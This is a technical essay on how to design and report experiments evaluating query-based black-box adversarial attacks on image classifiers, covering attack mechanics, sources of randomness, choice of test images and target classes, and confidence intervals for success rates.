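# Experimental design and reproducibility in query-based black-box adversarial attacks

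## How a query-based attack works and where chance enters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed list. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how a neural network, VGG-19, might correctly recognise a tiger cat but label the altered picture a bus after someone changes the pixel values in a particular way. People often cannot see the difference between the two pictures.

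An attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to each pixel will increase the model's error most. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, so in a query-based attack they submit an image, read the answer, change the image and submit it again, often thousands of times. Each submission and its answer make up one query, and the model under attack is called the victim model. Queries take time and money, and a long series of similar images may look like fraud to the operator. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the largest number of queries that an attack may use on one image.

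An attacker who cannot calculate a good direction has to try some, and nearly every query-based attack chooses what to try with a random number generator. Experimenters usually pick the test images at random too. So when a new attack appears to need half as many queries as an old one, the difference may come partly from the method and partly from these random choices. Separating the two requires knowing what a single run does and where it depends on chance.

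### What the attacker sees and what the attacker wants

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the score, usually a probability, that the victim model assigns to each class. In a decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, also lists an intermediate case, in which a service returns scores for only the top few classes.

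Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, the target class, and is much harder when there are many classes. Both start with a source image, which the victim model classifies correctly, and try to stay near it. Distortion is the distance between the source image and the altered one. In the l2 norm it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. In the l-infinity norm it is the largest change to any pixel value. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with values scaled from 0 to 1, an l2 distortion of 3.0, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about two steps out of 255, whereas an l-infinity limit of 0.05 allows a change of nearly thirteen steps in every value, which is enough to see.

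Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, who put 29 query-based attacks into one code base, write the task as two optimisation problems. Let x be the source image, y its true label, t the target class, x′ the altered image and D the distortion. A decision-based attacker, who sees only the label f(x′), solves

minimise D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y (untargeted) or f(x′) = t (targeted).

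A score-based attacker, who sees a score p(x′, j) for every class j, usually fixes a distortion limit ε and solves

minimise max(0, Δ) subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where

Δ = p(x′, y) − max { p(x′, j) : j ≠ y } (untargeted) or

Δ = max { p(x′, j) : j ≠ t } − p(x′, t) (targeted).

The margin Δ is the lead that the attacker still has to overturn. Suppose the victim model scores a picture of a cat as cat 0.70, fox 0.20 and dog 0.10. The untargeted margin is 0.50, and the margin for the target class "dog" is 0.60. A small change to the picture then shifts the scores to cat 0.40, fox 0.45 and dog 0.15. The untargeted attack has succeeded, since its margin is now −0.05, and the targeted margin has halved to 0.30. A decision-based attacker would have seen only the label change from "cat" to "fox", and if the target was "dog", could not have told that the attack had come closer. This lack of feedback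 is the main reason decision-based attacks need so many more queries.

Individual attacks depart from these common formulas. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) use the margin for untargeted attacks but found that it wastes queries in targeted ones. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than the target changes from one step to the next, so that successive alterations cancel out. Their targeted version instead minimises the cross-entropy, which depends on the scores of all classes.

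### One run in four steps

A run is one execution of an attack on one image. Zheng and colleagues divide it into four blocks: initialise, query the victim model, propose a change, and accept or reject the change. The last three repeat until the attack meets its goal or exhausts the budget.

Square Attack is one example of a score-based method. Its untargeted l-infinity form starts by laying vertical stripes one pixel wide over the source image, each with a randomly chosen colour at the full strength ε. It queries the victim model and computes the margin. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts the colour inside it up or down at random in each channel. It queries the model again and keeps the square if the margin has shrunk; otherwise, it discards the square and draws another. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule during the run.

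Chance plays a large part in this attack. With the recommended setting, the first square on a 224-by-224 picture has a side of 50 pixels. It can take 175 × 175 positions and eight combinations of signs, so the attack draws its first proposal from 245,000 possibilities. Sometimes the attack succeeds before it proposes any square. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a median of one query on the VGG-16-BN network, which means that the initial random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images the attack broke.

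A decision-based run uses the same four blocks but searches in the opposite direction. It starts far from the source image, at an image that already has a wrong label (or the target label), and works back towards the source. Starting at the source would give no guidance, because every small change there returns the same label. The acceptance check tests whether the new image still has the label the attacker wants. Because the attack has a misclassified image from the start, it uses queries to reduce the distortion.

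### The attacks that serve as examples

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a random walk. At each step, it draws a random direction, moves along a sphere around the source image, then moves slightly closer to the source, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. It needs little tuning but many queries. On a ResNet-50 network, it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, averaged over 20 images. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019, one image would take about eleven hours.

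The allowance comes from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which introduced a method that sharply cut the number of queries. The attack first finds the decision boundary, where the label changes, by repeatedly halving the line between its current image and the source. It then submits a batch of randomly perturbed copies of the boundary image and averages the random directions, giving each a plus sign if its copy keeps the wrong label and a minus sign if it doesn't. The average points roughly into the adversarial region, so the attack steps that way and then returns to the boundary at a point closer to the source. The batch begins at 100 copies and grows with the square root of the round number.

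*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches over directions instead of images. In any direction away from the source image, the label changes at some distance, and the attack looks for the direction in which that distance is shortest. To estimate which way to turn, it tilts the current direction by a random vector and uses one query to check whether the boundary is now nearer or farther. Each estimate combines the results from 200 such vectors.

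RamBoAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) runs HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT until progress stalls, then switches to a different kind of search that moves randomly chosen square blocks of pixels towards the source image, and finishes with Sign-OPT. It is designed for hard cases, which are pairs of source and starting images on which a given attack's distortion stays above a set level even after using all its queries.

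Two of the examples, Square Attack and Bandits, are score-based. The previous pages followed a run of Square Attack. Bandits, from *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), estimates the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. It saves queries by assuming that the gradient resembles the one at the previous, similar image and that, like an image, it tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels. It updates the estimate after each answer using a bandit method, one of a family of algorithms for learning from partial feedback.

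### What experimenters measure

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack meets its goal within the distortion limit and the query budget. If dᵢ(Q) is the smallest distortion that the attack has reached on image i after Q queries, and there are n images, then

success rate (ε, Q) = (number of images with dᵢ(Q) ≤ ε) / n.

A success rate can be interpreted only if both ε and Q are given. Cheng and colleagues tested Sign-OPT on 100 ImageNet images with ε set to 3.0 in the l2 norm. It succeeded on 8% of the images after 4,000 queries, 50% after 30,000 and 90% after 160,000. Guessing Smart, an older attack, succeeded on 12% at all three budgets. It therefore led Sign-OPT by four images at the smallest budget and trailed far behind at the other two.

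The failure rate is one minus the success rate. Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly after the attack. The total includes images that the model got wrong before the attack. According to Chen and colleagues, robust accuracy equals the original accuracy times the failure rate, so a model with 76% accuracy and a 90% success rate against it has a robust accuracy of 7.6%. A restart is a further run on the same image, and the experimenter keeps only the best result for each image, so a success rate after fifty restarts is not comparable with the success rate of a single run.

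Papers on score-based attacks usually also report the mean and median number of queries, which can differ widely. On VGG-16-BN, Square Attack has a median of one query but a mean of 31, because a few images take hundreds or thousands. Researchers commonly compute both figures over successful runs only, since a failed run gives a censored query count, which shows only that success would have taken more queries than the budget allowed.

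Decision-based attacks can stop at any moment and still have a misclassified image, so the natural measure is the median distortion at a given query budget. Vo and colleagues also report the mean, because a median can hide the hard cases. Suppose an attack reaches a distortion of 0.3 on ninety images and gets stuck at 5.0 on ten. The mean is 0.77, but the median is 0.3, as it would be if the attack had reached 0.3 on all hundred. Papers also report distortion in different units. Brendel and colleagues give the median squared distance divided by the number of pixel values, which produces figures such as 0.0000001 for ImageNet. These cannot be compared with a distortion of 3.0 without converting one of them.

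### The random elements, in the order in which an experimenter meets them

| Element | What varies | When it is settled | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | Which source images the attack faces | Once per experiment | Chen and colleagues: 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, equal numbers per class; for ImageNet, 100 images from ten random classes |
| Target classes (targeted attacks only) | Which wrong label the attack must reach | Once per image | Chen and colleagues: any incorrect label, with equal probability |
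| Starting points | Where the search begins | Once per image, and usually again at each restart | Random noise (untargeted) or a random image of the target class (targeted) |
| Draws inside the algorithm | Directions, positions, signs | At every query, or in batches of queries | A fresh square in Square Attack; 200 vectors per estimate in Sign-OPT |
| Victim model, its training | The weights of the network | Once per experiment | A network that the experimenters train themselves |
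| Victim model, its answers | The output for one and the same input | At every query, if the model has a random component | Dropout, which switches off random units, left on as a defence |
| Software | Preprocessing, library versions, bugs | Once per experiment, and not by a random draw | The published code of Bandits |

The timing column matters most for the arithmetic. An experiment on 1,000 images draws a target class 1,000 times, so lucky and unlucky draws largely offset each other in the average. It draws the victim model's weights only once. If that network happens to be unusually vulnerable to a particular attack, all 1,000 results are biased in the attack's favor, and testing another 9,000 images will not reveal the bias. The test images are an intermediate case because the experimenter draws the sample once, but a larger sample reduces the effect of chance.

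Experimenters can remove some sources of chance entirely. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Brendel and colleagues set each image's target to the next label in the list, so anyone can reconstruct the assignment. On ImageNet, they drew targets at random but used the same ones for every attack. A method can also involve more chance than is apparent from its summary. For example, Sign-OPT starts its untargeted attack from the best of 100 random directions, which reduces the effect of a bad draw but doesn't eliminate it.

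A run makes thousands of random draws inside the algorithm, but their effects do not always average out, because an early draw can commit the search to one region. When Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on a single image, the runs ended at two distinct solutions. Both were at similar distances from the source, so the reported distortion would have been about the same for either. Vo and colleagues constructed a case in which the distortion does change. They drew a curved boundary in a plane, fixed the source and the starting point, and ran each attack 100,000 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the sequence of pseudo-random draws. HopSkipJump found the nearest point across the boundary in 2.5% of the runs and otherwise stopped short of it; Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never found it. The example shows that an attack can return a good or a bad answer depending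 only on the seed, even when the image and starting point are fixed, but a two-dimensional case is little evidence of how often this happens on real images.

Software belongs in the table because it can change the results just as a random draw can, even though it is not itself chosen at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the published Bandits code skipped the standardisation of pixel values used in training when it selected correctly classified images, and so picked the wrong set. With the error corrected, the l-infinity failure rate on VGG-16-BN was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. Part of a new attack's apparent lead over the published figure would therefore have come from the preprocessing bug.

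### Repeating the numbers and repeating the conclusion

People who ask whether an experiment is reproducible may have either of two questions in mind.

Repeating an experiment with the same images, target classes, starting points, seeds, weights and software should give the same results, or nearly the same where the hardware rounds differently. If only the seeds change, the results should be similar. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this for Square Attack by running it with ten seeds on 1,000 ImageNet images against one ResNet-50. The l2 version needed 638 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 12 across seeds. Bandits needed 939 on average against the same network, and random variation in Square Attack cannot explain a gap of that size.

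The other question is whether the conclusion would hold on new images, new target classes and new victim models. Running ten seeds on one set of images and one network does not answer it, and neither does a perfect rerun of released code. In the same paper's l2-norm comparison of three untargeted attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack had the lowest failure rate at 7.1%, against 9.8% for Bandits and 35.5% for SimBA, a simpler score-based search. In the targeted comparison on the same network, Square Attack had the highest failure rate at 33.5%, against 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for SimBA. The targeted test also used fewer images and a larger budget, so the change in ranking may not be due to the goal alone. Still, reproducing the 7.1% exactly would not have revealed that the ranking could change.

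A fixed seed and a public repository serve the first purpose well and take little effort. The second requires fresh draws of whatever the claim is supposed to cover, which takes much more work, and most studies have not done it. After reviewing 164 black-box attacks, Suya and colleagues observed that evaluations typically rely on success rates and query counts and ignore how success varies from one example or task to another.

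## Choosing the test images

An attack may succeed on some images after a few queries and fail on others even after using the whole query budget, so its success rate depends on which images the experimenter used. The experimenter has to decide which dataset to draw from, how to select the images, what to do with those the victim model already misclassifies, and how many to use. A paper may report all four choices in one sentence. In *GuidedRay*, for instance, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three datasets and ran their targeted decision-based attack once on each image.

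### The pool and the sampling rule

Experimenters usually choose images from a public dataset that were held out from the victim model's training, because a network may be unusually confident about images it was trained on. They use the 50,000-image validation set for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the 10,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes. Zheng and colleagues attack 1,000 ImageNet images and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set removes random variation from image selection, as long as the claim concerns only that set.

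The simplest method is to draw images uniformly at random from the pool. But 1,000 ImageNet images drawn this way miss more than a third of the classes and include several images from some of the others. Zheng and colleagues instead draw one image from each class, which they describe as typical for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, drawing the same number of images from each class also represents the classes equally.

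Suppose an attack succeeds on every image in half of the classes and on 80% of the images in the other half, for an overall success rate of 90%. Estimating that rate from one random image per class then gives 11% less variance than estimating it from the same number of images drawn uniformly from all classes. The gain is small because most of the variation is between images of the same class.

Taking many images from a few classes increases the variance of the measured success rate. Chen and colleagues' 100 ImageNet images, for example, came from only ten classes. With ten images per class and the success rates of the made-up example, the variance is twice that of a uniform draw, so the 100 images give about as precise an estimate as 50 drawn uniformly. In general, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per class and ρ is the correlation between results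 within a class (0.11 in the example). A small test set should therefore cover as many classes as possible. In targeted attacks, the experimenter may also want to balance the target classes against the source classes.

### Images that the model already gets wrong

An untargeted attack isn't needed if the victim model already misclassifies the original image. Counting such images as successes attributes the model's own errors to the attack, which can greatly inflate its success rate. Zheng and colleagues report that their ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.13% on the ImageNet validation set. A second ResNet-50, defended by a fast form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), reaches only 43.46%. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the images that the undefended network classifies correctly, but on only a tenth of those that the defended network does. On 1,000 images, it has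 381 real successes against the undefended network, which misclassifies another 239 without any attack. Against the defended network, it has 43 real successes, and the network misclassifies another 565 without any attack. Counting both as successes gives rates of 62% and 61%, so the defence appears to make almost no difference.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by dividing only by the number of images that were not adversarial at the start. This leaves about 761 of their 1,000 images for the undefended network and about 435 for the defended one, which makes the second success rate less certain than the first. Yuan and colleagues exclude such images before choosing their 1,000, so they always divide by 1,000. Their victim models have accuracies of 95.2% on CIFAR-10, 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 74.4% on ImageNet, so the exclusion removes about one in twenty CIFAR-10 images and one in four ImageNet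 images. The removed images are probably the ambiguous ones, and the rest are not a random sample of the pool.

If the rule is one image per class, it also matters whether the experimenter draws the images before or after excluding those the model misclassifies. Drawing first removes roughly 240 ImageNet classes for a network with 76% accuracy. Redrawing within each class until the model classifies an image correctly keeps all the classes and gives them equal weight, including those the model seldom recognises. A uniform draw from all correctly classified images gives more weight to the classes the model recognises well. Each procedure is defensible, but they estimate slightly different success rates.

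Excluding misclassified images also makes the test set depend on the victim model. Two networks with the same accuracy misclassify different images, so each is tested on a different set. When an experimenter compares the two networks, part of the difference in results may therefore come from the images. Two attacks on the same network still use the same images if both programs preprocess them in the same way. The fault in the published Bandits code was in this preprocessing step.

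One remedy is to keep only the images that every network classifies correctly. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, did this for seven ImageNet networks. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the altered image on one network and submits it to another. Their rule left 19,025 images, or 38% of the validation set. A network with 76% accuracy classifies about 38,000 images correctly, so the common set holds only half the images an attacker could use against it. Ozbulak and colleagues call the result a best-case analysis, since the filter removes every image that is hard for at least one network. The least accurate network excludes the most images, and adding another weak one would change the test images for all the others.

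Another remedy is to judge success against the model's own prediction instead of the true label. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, defines the success rate as the share of images whose predicted label changes. It uses this measure instead of robust accuracy because robust accuracy depends on the model's initial accuracy. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a score-based attack that paints thin rectangles over the image, also requires the label to differ from the model's original prediction. With this definition, experimenters can use the same images for every network without crediting the attack with existing errors. However, if a model misclassifies a fox as a cat, an attack that changes the label to "fox" also counts as a success. Success rates from papers with different definitions are therefore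 hard to compare, especially for defended models, which tend to make more errors on unaltered images.

### How many images

Suppose that an attack succeeds on a share p of n images drawn at random from a large pool. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The textbook version, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rates near 0 or 100%, which are common in this field. If an attack succeeds on all 100 of 100 images, the textbook interval has no width at all. The Wilson interval does not have this flaw. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

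[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 90 successes on 100 images, the middle of the interval is (0.900 + 0.019) / 1.038 = 0.885 and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.0316 / 1.038 = 0.060, so the attack's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82.6% to 94.5%. On 1,000 images, the same 90% success rate gives a range of 88.0% to 91.7%.

A simpler calculation applies when an attack succeeds on every test image. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n images is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. An attack that succeeds on all 100 images in a test could therefore have a true failure rate of about 3%.

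| Images attacked | 95% interval if 50% succeed | 95% interval if 90% succeed | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.4–59.6% | 82.6–94.5% | 3% |
| 500 | 45.6–54.4% | 87.1–92.3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 46.9–53.1% | 88.0–91.7% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 48.6–51.4% | 89.1–90.8% | 0.06% |

The formula uses the number of images in the denominator, which for Zheng and colleagues' defended network is about 435, not 1,000.

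Small samples can make a modest difference look meaningful. Cheng and colleagues tested Sign-OPT on 100 images and measured an 8% success rate after 4,000 queries, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 15.0%. An older attack reached 12% with the same number of queries, which is well inside that interval.

When Ozbulak and colleagues reviewed the ImageNet studies that existed in 2021, 1,000 appeared to be the most common number of source images. Djilani and colleagues use 5,000. In two attack papers from 2026, Yuan and colleagues use 1,000 images per dataset, and Gupta and colleagues use 500 from ImageNet and 500 from the CIFAR test sets. STROKE has a reported success rate of 100.0% against the VGG-16 network. If that means no failures on 500 images, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Similarly, in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, RayS, an older decision-based attack,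 reached none of its 1,000 ImageNet targets within 5,000 queries, so its true success rate might be as high as 0.3%.

The number of queries required is the main obstacle to larger samples. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many images, and each image may use its full query budget. Zheng and colleagues allow 100,000 queries per image for targeted attacks, so 1,000 images can take up to 100 million queries for one attack on one network. An experimenter with a fixed total number of queries can attack more images only by giving each one a smaller budget.

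A plus-or-minus figure in a results table may omit this uncertainty. Djilani and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeded on 16.05 ± 0.21% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The 0.21 cannot reflect the choice of images, because some other attacks in the same table have a spread of 0.00, which would be almost impossible if the images had changed between runs. For a rate of 16% on 5,000 images, sampling the images alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, more than twice the reported figure.

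### Testing the choice on five subsets

Zheng and colleagues tested directly how much the random choice of images affects results. They drew five random subsets of the ImageNet validation set, each with one image from each of the 1,000 classes, and ran their collection of attacks on all five. For each attack, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of the success rate and of the average number of queries across the five subsets. The standard deviations were small, and the attacks ranked in the same order as in the benchmark's main results. Zheng and colleagues concluded that one image per class is enough to reflect how well an attack performs.

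They then measured the spread between single images. They took five images from each class, calculated the standard deviation of the five results, and averaged it over all 1,000 classes. This time the error bars were long. The plot does not list their values, but for success rates one can estimate the spread. The attack on each image either succeeds or fails, so at a 90% success rate the standard deviation of a single result is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 percentage points. Averaging over 1,000 images divides this by √1,000, which leaves just under one point.

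The error bars were therefore almost certain to be short, whichever attack was tested. Zheng and colleagues explain in a footnote that the variance of an average over C images is about C times smaller than that of a single result. If a single result lies between 0 and N, its standard deviation can't exceed N/2, and that of the average can't exceed N/(2√C). With 1,000 images, this limit is 1.6 points for the success rate and 158 queries for the average query count at a budget of 10,000.

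The stable order of the attacks is more informative, with two reservations. First, Zheng and colleagues compared their main results with the order of the averages over five subsets, and an average over 5,000 images varies less than the result from any one subset. Second, an attack that leads by ten points will keep its lead on nearly any subset of 1,000 images, but one that leads by a single point may lose it on another subset. The experiment therefore supports broad rankings but cannot settle close ones. Five values also give only a rough estimate of the spread, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated value.

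Ozbulak and colleagues' results agree with those of the previous experiment, although theirs concern transfer attacks and the previous experiment includes query-based ones. They drew 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, recorded how often the altered images also fooled another network, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and they warned that random sampling can produce conflicting results. Ordinary sampling error accounts for nearly all of this gap. At a success rate near 50%, the result of a 1,000-image draw has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 such draws usually lie almost four standard deviations on either side of the mean, which makes a gap of about 12 points. A single draw will usually land within about three points of the result for the full set.

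The choice of victim model can affect results more than the choice of images, and redrawing the images does not test for this. In the same benchmark, two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder for most attacks than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. But for Sign-OPT, Bandits and two other attacks, the older Inception-V3 was about as hard as the newer networks, or harder. A ranking of attacks that holds across five image subsets on one network may therefore change on another.

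### What makes an image hard to attack

Zheng and colleagues ran all their query-based attacks against ResNet-50 with an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and a budget of 10,000 queries, then sorted the images by the number of queries they took. Some images resisted every attack or required many queries from all of them. This suggests that difficulty depends to a considerable extent on the image and the victim model. A sample with too many hard images will therefore lower the success rate of every attack, and someone who compares a new attack's result with an old one from another paper may mistake an easy sample for a better method.

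Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to where the image lies relative to the decision boundary. In their two-dimensional pictures of the boundaries around easy, medium and hard images, the easy images lay near the boundary, often in a fragmented area where several classes meet, and the hard ones lay far inside their own class's region. This makes sense for untargeted attacks, which only need to cross the nearest boundary. However, the evidence is visual, and each picture shows one flat slice through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so the nearest boundary may lie in a direction outside the slice.

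Distance can't fully explain why some images are harder to attack either, because Zheng and colleagues note that a white-box attack can succeed on an image where a black-box attack fails. An adversarial example then exists within the distortion limit, but the black-box search doesn't find it within its budget. They compared the paths of the two kinds of attack on a few images in a targeted setting and attribute the difference to the exact gradient, which only the white-box attack has. An image's difficulty thus depends partly on how far away the boundary is and partly on how hard it is to find a way there.

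An experimenter can partly predict how hard an image will be to attack before running any attack. Ozbulak and colleagues divided each image's second-highest class probability by its highest, so a ratio close to 1 means the model rates two classes as almost equally likely. Across three attacks, this ratio had correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 with the number of networks the altered image fooled, and of −0.54 to −0.64 with the l2 distortion it needed. They also found that, for 9,615 of the 19,025 images, plain noise or a change of contrast alone made at least one of the seven networks misclassify the image, though their distortion limit was generous, at 38 steps out of 255.

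Ozbulak and colleagues propose removing the images with the highest and lowest ratios before sampling. This reduced the gap between the best and worst draws from 12.5 to 7.6 points, though part of the reduction may arise simply because repeated draws of 1,000 share more images when the pool is smaller. The larger problem is that the success rate then describes only images of middling difficulty, and attacks often differ most on hard images. Sorting the images by ratio and drawing the same number from each tenth of the list would also steady the result, without excluding any images from the pool. If the ratio had a correlation of 0.5 with success, the variance would fall by about a quarter. That correlation is a guess for query-based attacks, since Ozbulak and colleagues tested the ratio only on transfer attacks.

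### Fixed public subsets

Researchers could also all use the same images. Djilani and colleagues attack the 5,000 ImageNet validation images whose identifiers RobustBench uses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced this public leaderboard of defended models in *RobustBench* because they found that evaluations were often faulty and overstated models' robustness. A shared subset is most useful when a researcher wants to compare a new result with a published one but cannot rerun the older attack. The choice of images then cannot explain a difference between the results, and nobody can try several samples and report only the most favorable result. Software faults are also easier to find, because a rerun on identical images should come close to the published number. For others to use the same images, researchers must publish the identifiers.

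Papers that test on the same subset of images share its sampling error but don't reduce it. If the 500 images a field has settled on happen to be easy to attack, every paper will report success rates that are too high, and the agreement between papers will look like confirmation.

Reusing test images also introduces bias. Croce and colleagues describe how researchers came to test new attacks on the same two publicly available defended models for each dataset, and warn that some attacks may already have overfitted to them, meaning that their design suits those models better than others. Attacks can overfit to test images in the same way. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of an attack, all with a true success rate of 50%, and reports the best result. If the 20 results were independent, the best would exceed 50% by about nine points on 100 images and by about three points on 1,000. Results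 on the same images tend to rise and fall together, so the real bias is smaller. But it always favours the attack that its designers tuned, and researchers usually run the older attack they compare it with at its default settings.

Researchers can prevent this by choosing the settings on one set of images and running the final comparison once on another. Zheng and colleagues use the settings recommended in each attack's original paper where available, which at least keeps most of the tuning away from their own test images. The ImageNet validation set can be split into 50 separate subsets with one image per class, so a researcher who reports a result on a public subset can easily report another on fresh images. With 1,000 images in each subset and a success rate of about 90%, chance alone will seldom produce a difference of more than 2.6 percentage points. A larger drop on the fresh images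 suggests that the attack, or its settings, had become fitted to the public ones.

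## Choosing the target classes

An experimenter who runs a targeted attack must also give every source image a target class. When Gupta and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using strokes that covered a nominal 1% of the image and a limit of 10,000 queries, 92.8% of the untargeted attacks succeeded but only 31.8% of the targeted ones. Some targets are far harder to reach than others, so two experimenters who use the same images, attack and victim model but choose targets by different rules can report very different success rates.

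### Why some targets are harder to reach

A targeted attack has to move the source image into the region of one particular class, which may be far beyond the nearest decision boundary. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), a study of transfer attacks, gives the example of a cat picture, which a model will more easily mistake for a dog than for an airplane. When the study used random targets, its results fluctuated so much that the plots were hard to read.

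In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) measured the difficulty of every pair of handwritten digits in MNIST. They tried to turn each of 10,000 test images into all nine other digits, a total of 90,000 attempts. Their white-box attack switches pixels to full brightness, two at a time, until the network outputs the target label or the attack has altered 14.5% of the image. It succeeded in 97.05% of attempts, but the success rate varied between pairs. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The difficulty of a pair therefore depends on its direction, and turning an 8 into a 1 is much harder than turning a 1 into an 8.

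Some of this pattern may come from the attack, since brightening pixels is a poor way to turn a broad 8 into a thin 1. But *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports something similar for a one-step gradient attack, which can darken pixels too. That attack was untargeted, so each image could end up in any wrong class. After the attack, 52.4% of the images of a 1 were classified as an 8, 12.3% as a 2 and 9.2% as a 3.

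On CIFAR-10, *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) identifies dog and cat as a vulnerable pair, and suggests that if images of a class are easy to push into other classes, images from other classes are probably about as easy to push into it. For the digits 1 and 7, Papernot and colleagues found the opposite. Class pairs that are hard for one dataset and attack may therefore not be hard for another.

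Papernot and colleagues also combined distortion and success into one number, the hardness of turning source class s into target class t:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε the average distortion at that rate. They estimated it by running the attack with nine distortion limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. The measure works well only if nearly every attempt succeeds at the largest limit. If the success rate for some pair never exceeds 50%, the integral stops there and the pair looks easier than it is. This happens often with a limited query budget, so for query-based attacks it is safer to report success and distortion separately.

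### The rules in use

Let the labels run from 0 to K − 1, let y be the true label, and let p(x, j) be the score of class j on the unaltered image x. The table shows how many ordered pairs of source and target class each rule covers with 1,000 source images, drawn equally from all classes.

| Rule | Target class t | CIFAR-10 pairs covered (of 90) | ImageNet pairs covered (of 999,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
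| Uniform random | Any label except y, with equal probability | Almost certainly all 90 | 1,000 |
| Next label | (y + 1) mod K | 10 | 1,000 |
| Least likely | The j with the smallest p(x, j) | Depends on the model | At most 1,000 |
| All targets | Every label except y | 90 | 999,000 |

Experimenters often choose the target class uniformly at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues drew one random target for each image, as did Gupta and colleagues, who kept it fixed throughout the attack. Drawing targets adds randomness to the results, but the confidence intervals of the previous section already include it if the experimenter draws both the images and the targets at random.

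On ImageNet, 1,000 draws cover only 0.1% of the class pairs. This low coverage hardly affects the precision of an estimated average, which depends on the number of draws. But it rules out conclusions about particular pairs, since almost all of them have no image in the sample. A small sample may also miss rare failures. If one in a hundred combinations of image and target is hard, 100 draws have a 37% chance of containing none, while 1,000 draws will contain about ten.

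Random targets can distort a comparison if they are drawn separately for each attack. In their targeted l-infinity test, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 images, took the results of most rival attacks from an earlier paper, and ran one rival on 100 images. The attacks almost certainly had different targets, so some of the difference in their results may be due to luck. Drawing the targets once and using the same list for every attack avoids this.

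The next-label rule, which Brendel and colleagues used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, covers only 11% of CIFAR-10's class pairs, no matter how many images the experimenter adds. CIFAR-10's labels are in alphabetical order, so the target for a dog is always a frog. On ImageNet, classes with neighbouring numbers are often similar, such as golden retriever and Labrador retriever, so the rule would tend to select easy targets.

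The least-likely rule comes from Kurakin and colleagues. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains the reasoning: when many classes are similar, an untargeted attack may only make a model mistake one breed of dog for another, which matters less than mistaking a person for a bird. The rule involves no random draw, but the targets depend on the victim model. Two networks may get different targets for the same image, which may explain a difference in their results. The experimenter also needs the model's scores to apply the rule, even if the attack uses only labels.

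### Best, average and worst case

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results for three choices of target class. The average case uses a target chosen uniformly at random. The best case attacks every wrong label and reports the easiest to reach, and the worst case reports the hardest. The attacks are white-box, but the results show how much the choice of target can matter.

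| Dataset and attack | Measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | Mean distortion | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | Success rate | 99% | 51% | 1% |
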